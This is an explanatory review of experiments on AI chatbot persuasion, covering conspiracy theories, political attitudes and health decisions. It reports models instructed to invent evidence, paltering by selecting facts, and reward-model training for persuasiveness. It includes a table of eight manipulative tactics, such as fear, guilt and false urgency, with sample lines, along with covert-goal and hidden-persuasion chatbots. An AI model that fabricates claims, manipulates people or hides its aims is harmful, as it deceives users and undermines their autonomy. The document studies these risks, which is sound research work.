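A truth constraint in a chatbot's instructions protects people only if whoever writes the instructions chooses to include it. The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, tested what happens without one by giving four of the most capable models of the time permission to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, xAI's Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points when instructed to raise it. It argued for the theory in only 21 per cent of conversations and against it in most of the others. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false, compared with 41 per cent for Claude and more than 80 per cent for Grok and Gemini.

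GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build something like a truth constraint into a model, and that it can hold even against a hostile operator. But the model's own opinion then determines which theories it will defend. A model that wrongly thought a real conspiracy was a myth would argue people out of a true belief and refuse to argue for it.

The other models stated falsehoods because they were following instructions, and ordinary use may be quite different. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard, which used false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

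False beliefs that a model has created also seem easy to correct, at least straight away. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and participants had a second conversation in which its false claims were rebutted. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before participants had talked to any AI. One person in the second experiment was 49 per cent sure at the start that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99 per cent sure after talking to the model, and 10 per cent sure after the correction. But participants learned of the deception within minutes and received a rebuttal of exactly what they had just read, neither of which happens when a chatbot misleads someone at home.

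Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Promotion had much less effect. Even Claude and Grok raised the share who would post in favour by less than 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Beliefs had moved about equally in both directions, so the difference must lie in what people are willing to say in public. The researchers suggest that people are wary of sharing something that might be false because it could damage their reputation. If so, this caution would limit the spread of a false theory without protecting the person who has come to believe it. The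 posts were hypothetical, though, and a person who will not post a theory may still act on it.

### What three true facts can do

Under the truth constraint, the model arguing for conspiracy theories still raised belief in them by 4.6 points, using mostly accurate claims. It could still pick out suggestive facts, leave out their context or put two of them side by side to imply a link. This is paltering, as in the message that gave only the favourable facts about the blood-pressure tablet. *Artful paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) opens with Bill Clinton's 1998 statement that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky, which was technically true then. Rogers told the Los Angeles Times (2016) that people who palter think it less wrong than lying, but people who discover that someone has paltered to them react as if they had been lied to.

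Persuaders who are free to lie seldom rely on paltering alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) covers 3,563 conversations with human and AI persuaders, some of whom tried to steer people to a wrong answer. Persuaders used misleading truths without any falsehoods in only 51 of these conversations. A rule to tell the truth, however, removes the easier option of lying and so gives a determined persuader a reason to palter. Judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, which suggests that a rule against paltering would be harder to enforce than a rule against lying.

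A small calculation shows how much damage selection can do. Suppose that ten independent facts bear on a claim. Each shifts the odds by a factor of two, three of them towards the claim and seven against it, and the listener starts at even odds. Someone who hears only the three favourable facts reaches odds of

2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1,

which is a belief of 8/9, or 89 per cent. Someone who hears all ten reaches

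2³ / 2⁷ = 1/16,

or odds of 1 to 16, which is a belief of 1/17, or 6 per cent. Every statement the first listener heard was true and relevant, and the reasoning was faultless given what the listener knew. If the claim is false, that listener's Brier score is a poor 0.79.

A listener who knows the speaker selected the facts should respond differently, but the right response depends on how the speaker selected them. Suppose each fact has a two-thirds chance of pointing towards the claim if the claim is true and a one-third chance if it is false, which gives the factor of two.

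| What the listener hears | What the listener assumes | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three favourable facts | These are all the facts there are | 89% |
| Three favourable facts | There are ten, and the speaker gives every favourable one | 6% |
| Three favourable facts | There are ten, and the speaker stops after three favourable ones | 59% |
| Three favourable facts | The speaker is equally likely to know three facts or ten, and gives every favourable one | 51% |

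If the speaker gives every favourable fact out of ten, and there are three, the listener can infer that the other seven are unfavourable, so selection does no harm. If the speaker would have stopped at three in any case, the listener learns only that at least three of the ten were favourable. The chance of this is 99.7 per cent if the claim is true and 70.1 per cent if it is false, so the odds rise only to 1.42 to 1. In the last row, the three facts might be everything the speaker knows, which would support the claim, or the speaker might be holding back seven others. These possibilities almost cancel out, so the listener's odds barely change.

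The last row most resembles talking to a language model, because the user can't tell how much contrary evidence the model could have produced. Economists have studied the same problem with sellers. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller who can prove any true claim will end up disclosing everything if buyers assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that this result fails when buyers don't know how much evidence the seller has and the seller can't prove there is no more.

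Real listeners are also less suspicious than the calculation requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

In Brenner, Koehler and Tversky's *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), students read one side's arguments in a legal dispute and guessed how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, had favoured the plaintiff. The researchers reminded them each time that the jurors knew more than they did. Even so, those who had read the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 on average, and those who had read the defendant's guessed 9.5. Students who had seen one side were also more confident than those who had seen both. Evidently,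 people can know that evidence is one-sided without knowing how far to correct for it.

The debunking model selected its facts too. In the example, someone who hears only the seven facts against the claim reaches a belief of 0.8 per cent, when all the evidence supports 6 per cent. The error is small because the model happens to argue for the side with stronger evidence. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the same method would mislead people whichever side the model argued for.

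### What stronger rules would cost

A rule of balance would require the model to present evidence on both sides. Presenting equal numbers of facts would be a mistake, since three for the claim and three against would leave the listener thinking it had a 50 per cent chance of being true. The model would have to present the evidence in proportion to its weight, so the model or its developer would first have to judge the whole question. Replies would also get longer, and a user who wanted help with one side of a debate would have to get it elsewhere.

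Including all the facts is not enough either. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave language models three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. Across 160 scenarios, the goal rarely changed which facts the models included, but it led them to put favourable facts earlier and choose more flattering words, as when someone calls a maximum of $8,900 "just $8,900". Leaving out one of only six facts would have been conspicuous, so a model that can draw on everything it knows about the moon landing may well omit more. Even a strict rule about which facts to include would still let the persuader choose their order and wording.

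Another rule would make the model disclose which side it has instructions to support. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for a policy. Labelling the chatbot as an AI made no difference to how far people's attitudes shifted, but showing people its instructions cut the average shift from 12.6 points to 6.3. Those instructions also told the chatbot to conceal its goal, so some of the drop may be a reaction to the concealment. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that warning people that AI may present information selectively reduced the shift by a similar proportion, 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the model would take did not reduce it significantly further.

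But halving everyone's response is a crude remedy. In the example, a listener who moves half as far still ends up at about 69 per cent after the three favourable facts, which is much too high. After the seven unfavourable facts, the same listener ends up at about 25 per cent and so learns less from the better-supported side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that disclosure made people see the chatbot as more manipulative and think worse of the campaign behind it, which could deter honest organisations from using chatbots.

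Disclosure may reduce persuasion less for conspiracy theories, since DebunkBot worked about as well when participants knew its aim. Perhaps people are less put off by knowing that someone is trying to persuade them when the evidence is strong. Ideally, disclosure would weaken the promotion of conspiracy theories more than it weakens debunking, but nobody has yet tested whether it does.

A third possibility is to require the model to state the best evidence against its own side. This would work better against theories that one decisive fact refutes than against those that fail on many small points. In the example, adding one of the seven unfavourable facts lowers the odds from 8 to 1 to 4 to 1, so the listener still gives the claim an 80 per cent probability. If instead a single fact shifted the odds against the claim by a factor of 100, stating it would lower that probability to 7 per cent.

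The rule would also require debunkers to give people the best case for a theory they are trying to discredit. That is a drawback if the listener had never heard the theory, though people who already half believe it have usually met its main arguments. If a model's goal is to win, it might also present a weak objection as the strongest, and users could rarely tell. One simple addition is to have listeners rate how strong the arguments they haven't seen are likely to be. When Brenner and colleagues asked some students to do this before guessing jurors' votes, the gap between the guesses of those who had read the plaintiff's side and those who had read the defendant's shrank from 7.1 votes to 2.7.

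The success of DebunkBot's Just-the-Facts version suggests that a developer who only wants to make people's beliefs more accurate could avoid many of these drawbacks by not assigning the AI a side.

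## Persuasion by volume of factual claims

An AI system can usually produce more facts in support of a position than anyone could check during a conversation. The conspiracy experiments suggest that facts, or what look like facts, account for most of the persuasion, but they don't show whether people respond to the strength of the facts or only to their number. Studies of political persuasion have examined this more closely by counting the claims.

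*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports an unusually large test, with 76,977 participants in Britain across three experiments (42,357 individuals, since many took part more than once). Each participant talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Most of the positions were about policy and had no correct answer, so a larger shift in agreement does not mean that people ended up with more accurate beliefs. The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 factual claims from the models' messages, and a version with web search to rate the claims' accuracy. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

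### Training and instructing a model to persuade

Post-training is any training that follows a model's initial learning from large amounts of text. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds aimed specifically at persuasion. One trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no significant difference. The other used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies.

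1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which an AI had tried to persuade someone, and recorded how far each person's attitude had moved.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation up to a given point. This copy became the reward model.
3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored the replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

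Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent. It raised the attitude shift produced by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this made the model at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, from a base of 9.8, perhaps because the candidate replies they generated at each turn were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

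This procedure comes close to what Klenk means by manipulation, because the reward model chooses replies for their predicted persuasiveness, whether or not they show the person a good reason. The replies it chose from the open models did contain more factual claims, about one more per conversation, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

Persuasiveness also depended on the instruction each model received, which was chosen at random from a set of eight. Models shifted attitudes by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points, or 27 per cent more, when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. Models may be bad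 at these techniques, so the result does not show that facts work better than they do when humans do the persuading.

Personalisation raised the persuasive effect by only 0.4 points, from a base of 8.5. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons in advance, and some also received details such as age and party. Models without this information still received the participant's reasons once the conversation began, so the small gain does not show that answering a person's own reasons is unimportant. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message of 200 words.

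### More claims and less accuracy

Across these instructions, information density was strongly correlated with persuasion. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions, and for 75 per cent among commercial models.

Claims tended to be less accurate when the AI made more of them. Overall, 81 per cent were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share dropped from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average conversation. The AI would make 22.5 claims instead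 of 5.6, and 30 per cent of them would be inaccurate instead of 16 per cent. That is roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with 5 and 1 in an average conversation.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly further but it became no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model under pressure to keep producing facts runs short of good ones. A truth constraint would therefore remove some of the errors, but it would not limit how many claims a model may use.

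These results do not prove that the number of claims causes the persuasion. The researchers randomised the instructions, and an instruction to use facts can change a model's tone and choice of argument as well as its number of claims. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), a *Nature* study of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, tested the role of facts more directly. Its models were less persuasive when they could not use facts and evidence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the effects of models that could use facts at several times those of typical political advertisements.

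Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general. The same objection applies to the No Facts version of DebunkBot, which also had to do without reasoning. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, with 19,145 participants, telling models to use facts gave no overall advantage. The instruction seemed to help Claude a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect on the share of people who supported its side from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers were not more persuasive either. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was and did not count claims, so their results are not strictly comparable with those based on claim counts. Still, the evidence that facts matter is stronger than the evidence that more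 of them always help.

### Champion debaters against AI

If making more factual claims is more persuasive, AI should have an advantage over people because it can write faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, they discussed British policy questions, and the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

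| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two further 4-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
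| AI | An instruction to use information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies reduced its lead over human debaters more than coaching the humans did. Normally the AI replied in under a second with 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In the second experiment, researchers delayed some of the AI's replies by about 92 seconds and kept them to roughly 51 words. It then made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

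Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can deliver, and the number of claims did closely predict persuasion across humans and AI. The coached debaters fit this explanation less well. Their 54 per cent gain was 1.6 extra claims, which puts them at just under five per conversation. They were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12, so they must have made up for the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better arguments.

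The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants also rated it higher for stirring emotion and for getting them to plan and commit, so facts may not have been the only reason for its success. When the researchers offered people a new £1 about four and a half months later, the conversation no longer had a detectable effect on what they gave.

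Outside such studies, few people may want to sit through a dense political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that attitudes barely changed when AI slipped the arguments into ordinary chats instead.

### Whether it is rational to be moved

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Anyone can reject 37 claims, but inspecting them is harder. Conversations in the expert comparison typically lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds for each of 37 claims, including the time to read the rest of each message and type a reply.

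Yet changing one's mind in response to claims one has not checked can be perfectly reasonable. People learn most of what they know from others, and a patient who accepts a doctor's account of five trials has not read them either. If a source is usually right, its claims deserve a discount, but they still count. In the earlier example, a fact had a two-thirds chance of pointing towards a claim if the claim was true and a one-third chance if it was false, so each favourable fact doubled the odds. Now suppose that the speaker reports facts as they come but makes up a favourable one 19 per cent of the time. Each favourable fact then multiplies the odds by

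(0.81 × 2/3 + 0.19) / (0.81 × 1/3 + 0.19) = 0.73 / 0.46 ≈ 1.6.

Three such facts should move a listener from even odds to about 4 to 1, or 80 per cent belief, compared with 89 per cent if the source were perfect. Each additional fact should still move the listener further.

Making more claims also makes it more likely that one of them will answer a particular person's doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, and it would be a harmless one. It fits the finding that a fixed list of 15 checked facts did much worse than conversations about recent conspiracy theories. A shift of 0.3 points per claim also doesn't suggest that people are especially gullible.

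The calculation assumes, however, that the speaker reports facts without selecting them. These models were arguing for a side, so they could select the facts that helped it, and they could hardly run out. People may treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one, which is a sensible shortcut when the advocate is human. Suppose a human advocate has a 60 per cent chance of finding 25 supporting facts for a sound position and a 20 per cent chance for an unsound one. Learning that the advocate has found 25 should then multiply the odds that the position is sound by 0.6/0.2 = 3, before the listener considers what the facts are. A language model might have a 99 per cent chance for a sound position and a 98 per cent chance for an unsound one. The factor is then 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, so the listener learns almost nothing from the length of the list. A listener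 who relied on the human figures would overestimate those odds about threefold, even if every claim were true.

Counting claims also overstates the evidence when the claims share sources. If 12 statistics come from three independent surveys, and each survey doubles the odds that a conclusion is true, the surveys together multiply the odds by 2³ = 8. A listener who treats each statistic as independent evidence as strong as a survey will multiply them by 2¹² = 4,096.

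In the expert comparison, people did not seem to weigh the claims carefully. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as closely linked as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford, who welcomes persuasion by language models, expects people to lose trust in models that spread made-up facts. People might lose that trust over years, as errors come to light, but they evidently do not lose it within a conversation.

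### Arguing back less

A person who has no time to check a claim can still object to it, and a good objection may expose a weak argument. People seem to object less when talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Pilot studies suggested that people argue less with an AI because they think its position is fixed and see little point in trying to change it.

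People can reasonably stop arguing for that reason, but it gives them little reason to agree. The model had the same instructions in both groups, so better evidence is unlikely to explain the difference, though greater trust might. Stanford (2025) reports that Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found people more open to opposing policy views when the views came from an AI. Some of that openness could be a fair response to a source that seems well informed. People also often argue simply to defend what they already believe, so objections are not always a sign of good thinking. But Tomaino's topics were matters of taste, where expertise should count for little.

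*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports a similar gap. People contradicted an AI persuader in 29 per cent of conversations and a human one in 39 per cent, though the humans and the AI also wrote different things. The label made no significant difference in the conspiracy study by Boissin and colleagues. It also cannot easily explain why AI beat the debaters, since nobody told those participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI's speed and the length of its replies could still have discouraged objections.

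If people had accepted the AI's claims without much thought, we would expect its effect to fade faster than that of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, but so little remained in either group that the comparison is weak. DebunkBot's effect did not decline significantly over two months, whereas the political conversations in the *Science* study had lost about 60 per cent of their effect after one month. This difference might mean that people thought less carefully about politics, or only that they kept hearing the other side.

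### Experiments that could settle it

The No Facts results show that facts contribute to persuasion, but not whether they persuade as evidence or by signaling a strong case. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of claims while holding their combined strength fixed. They could write a set of accurate claims, have independent judges rate how strongly each supports the position, and compare versions of the same message that contain different numbers of claims but are matched on total rating.

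| Change to a message with four strong claims | If people weigh the evidence | If people count the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Split the same evidence into 12 statements | No change | More persuasive |
| Add eight weak claims | Little change | More persuasive |
| Add eight strong, independent claims | More persuasive | More persuasive, but no more than with weak ones |

In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for a new university exam. Students who did not expect to take the exam responded mainly to the number of arguments, while those who might have to take it responded mainly to their quality. If the same holds for AI, a large number of claims would mislead people most on questions they don't think affect them, which may include many political questions.

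In the expert comparison, the slowed AI wrote less, replied later and made fewer claims, so nobody can tell which change removed its advantage. A second experiment would separate length from speed by testing four kinds of reply: long and fast, long and slow, short and fast, and short and slow. Some of the claims should be false, and participants who get slow replies should be able to look things up. If the extra time made only the false claims less persuasive, speed had been helping bad arguments persuade people. Asking half of the participants to write down an objection before giving their final rating would test Tomaino's explanation in the same way.

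Developers don't need to wait for the answer before limiting how many claims an AI makes, because doing so appears to reduce its persuasive effect fairly little. The slowed AI kept about 70 per cent of its effect. When Costello and colleagues told DebunkBot to be concise, it made about a third fewer claims, 17.7 per conversation, with no detectable loss of effect. At 0.3 points per claim, the expected loss would have been just under 3 points, which could easily go undetected in a group of 137 people. Even so, most of the effect remained, and the people who changed their minds had fewer claims to check.

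## Manipulative tactics and hidden aims compared with open argument

Limiting how many claims an AI makes seems to reduce its persuasiveness only slightly. Avoiding manipulation would also mean giving up tactics such as frightening people, making them feel guilty and hiding what the AI is trying to achieve. If these tactics work much better than open argument, a developer who gives them up will correct fewer false beliefs. Researchers can estimate the size of this loss by giving AI systems the same kind of goal and varying whether they manipulate people.

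### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The largest comparison of this kind comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements. Chance decided whether a participant would learn about the topic by

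- talking to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as turning the participant against a policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics;
- talking to the same model with a covert goal but no instruction to use the tactics, and with an instruction not to deceive or invent misinformation; or
- reading cards that favoured one side, without any AI.

The researchers chose eight tactics after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The examples below show how the AI might use each one on the user who stopped taking her blood-pressure tablet.

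| Tactic | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a danger or inventing one | "You could have a stroke tonight." |
| Appeal to guilt | Making people feel they have harmed someone | "Your children will pay for this." |
| Othering and maligning | Blaming a group without good grounds | "People who spread this rumour want you ill." |
| Doubt in one's environment | Undermining trust in other people or institutions | "You can't believe your friends or the papers." |
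| Doubt in one's perception | Undermining trust in one's own memory or judgement | "You probably imagined the side effects." |
| False promise | Offering a reward that is unlikely to come | "You'll never have heart trouble again." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing people to do as others do | "Everyone else your age takes theirs." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Inventing a deadline or a shortage | "You have to renew today." |

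Under this definition, an accurate warning is not an appeal to fear. This fits Noggle's view that fear in proportion to the danger is not manipulative.

Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after. If they began on the AI's side or at 50, the researchers counted their belief as strengthened when the rating moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. If they began on the other side, the researchers counted a change of sides when the rating crossed 50. In the investment studies, the rating was the share of an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in local currency) that participants would put into one of two funds.

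The researchers also gave participants two chances to act. The first was a free action, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. In the second, participants could give up part of a small bonus by donating it to a campaign group, staking it on their investment strategy or exchanging it for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

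The table shows the percentage of participants with each outcome, worked out from the counts in the paper.

| Outcome | Slanted cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and tactics | Significant gain from tactics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47 | 55 | 56 | No |
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 | No |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 | No |
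| Investment: strengthened belief | 17 | 42 | 49 | Yes |
| Investment: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 | No |
| Investment: asked for advice | 17 | 19 | 20 | No |
| Investment: staked bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 | No |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58 | 50 | 59 | Yes |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 | Yes |
| Health: asked for advice | 20 | 21 | 21 | No |
| Health: paid for trial | 10 | 10 | 11 | No |

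### What the tactics added

On policy and investment, the AI achieved most of its effect without the tactics. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI about a policy, the share who changed sides was 15 percentage points higher after talking to the covert-goal model than after reading the cards. The tactics added about 3 points to that, a difference that could be due to chance. The tactics did not significantly change what people did in any of the three domains.

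The tactics may still have had some effect. The model with tactics was ahead on all 12 outcomes, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. That would be surprising if the tactics did nothing, even given that the same people contributed to several outcomes. The studies could also have missed a moderate benefit. For whether people switched sides on a policy, the results are compatible with an advantage of up to 9 points.

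The tactics made the most difference in health, where they raised the share of people who changed sides by 14 percentage points. Yet *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, reports that the AI was least effective on health. Both are true because the covert-goal model did so badly there that it strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did. Participants rated its knowledge of health at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for policy, and found it repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The supplements were also fictitious, so the model had no real trials to cite, whereas it could draw on what it knew about a real policy.

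Manipulation may make up for a lack of evidence, or something other than the tactics may have helped. Akbulut and colleagues mention the instruction not to invent misinformation only for the covert-goal model, so the other model may have been less constrained by the facts and made up benefits for the supplements. The reported results do not distinguish between these explanations.

These health results may give only limited support to the view that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation. If tactics like these could persuade another 14 in every 100 people to take a medicine they need, more people would die without them, but a developer might gain nearly as much by fixing whatever made the covert-goal model dull and repetitive. The manipulative model did only 9 points better than a handful of cards at getting people to change sides, and about as well as the cards at strengthening beliefs.

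In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues found at least one of the tactics in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the covert goal. If replies were independent, the probability of at least one tactic in a five-reply conversation would be 84 per cent (1 − 0.697⁵) in the first case and 37 per cent (1 − 0.912⁵) in the second. The studies therefore compare more manipulation with less. The counts are rough because a language model made them. It agreed with experts on 95 per cent of clear examples but with ordinary raters on only 57 per cent of a harder set.

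Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other people and institutions. Plausibly, guilt trips annoy people, while an attack on the other side's sources gives them an excuse to ignore its evidence. These are only correlations, though, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may have used fear and guilt because someone was already resisting. To find out, researchers would have to choose the tactic at random for each conversation.

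### A covert goal is not open argument

The covert-goal model argued for one side without saying so, which is manipulation on some accounts, and it still occasionally used the eight tactics. It is therefore not an example of rational persuasion. Jones and Bergen expect that any AI system instructed to change people's opinions will probably mix rational and manipulative methods.

Simulated conversations, in which a second language model played the participant, suggest that giving a model a covert goal encourages manipulation. When the model's task was to help the simulated person reach a decision, 1.9 per cent of its replies contained at least one of the tactics. This rose to 22.3 per cent when the model had a covert goal and 64.5 per cent when it was told to manipulate. Developers who want to avoid these tactics should therefore look first at the goal they give the model. Banning the tactics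 may not remove them if the model is still rewarded for changing minds.

Participants hardly noticed the difference between the manipulative model and the covert-goal model. In the policy studies, they rated the first 3.5 out of 5 for balance and the second 3.7, and found them equally helpful.

The DeepMind studies show roughly how much manipulative tactics add to one-sided argument with a hidden aim. No participant talked to an AI that declared its goal, so the studies can't show the effect of hiding it. Earlier experiments on disclosure had mixed results. DebunkBot worked about as well when people knew that it would try to change their minds, but showing British adults a policy chatbot's instructions halved the chatbot's effect.

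### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Most experiments pay people to discuss an assigned topic, so they cannot show how well hidden persuasion works when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Kalla, Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski tested this by building a general-purpose chatbot and paying registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

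For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was told to raise the idea only where it fitted naturally, in a sentence or two, and at most once per conversation. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of them also had a single conversation in which an AI argued directly against their view.

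The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (about half a point). In a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1 point, which is not distinguishable from zero.

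The two groups received different amounts of argument, so the results don't show that open argument is ten times as powerful as hidden argument. Basic income came up in only 3.4 per cent of the hidden group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. It would have come up even less often if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page after five weeks. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People in the hidden group averaged about two such conversations, so they read roughly 120 words on the subject in eight weeks. The timing also differed, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately.

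Some of this can be corrected for. Being in the hidden group raised the chance of hearing the intended arguments by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard them because of the experiment was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Among people whose chatbot had an opportunity to raise basic income in the last 24 hours, the corresponding figure was 0.14, which suggests that part of the effect had worn off in other cases. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, however. Nor does either figure allow for how short the hidden arguments were.

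An earlier test during the first four weeks came closer to equal exposure. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed to present either a positive or a balanced view. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. Hidden slant can therefore work when people spend a whole conversation on the topic. The effect was about half that of the open conversation on basic income, but the topics and survey questions differed, so this comparison cannot show which method is stronger either.

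The trial shows that secrecy limits how much an AI can say. The information-dense conversations that change minds most are hard to conceal, so an AI that has to stay unnoticed must wait for an opening and keep its argument short. Even with this cautious approach, people in the hidden group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to feel that their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

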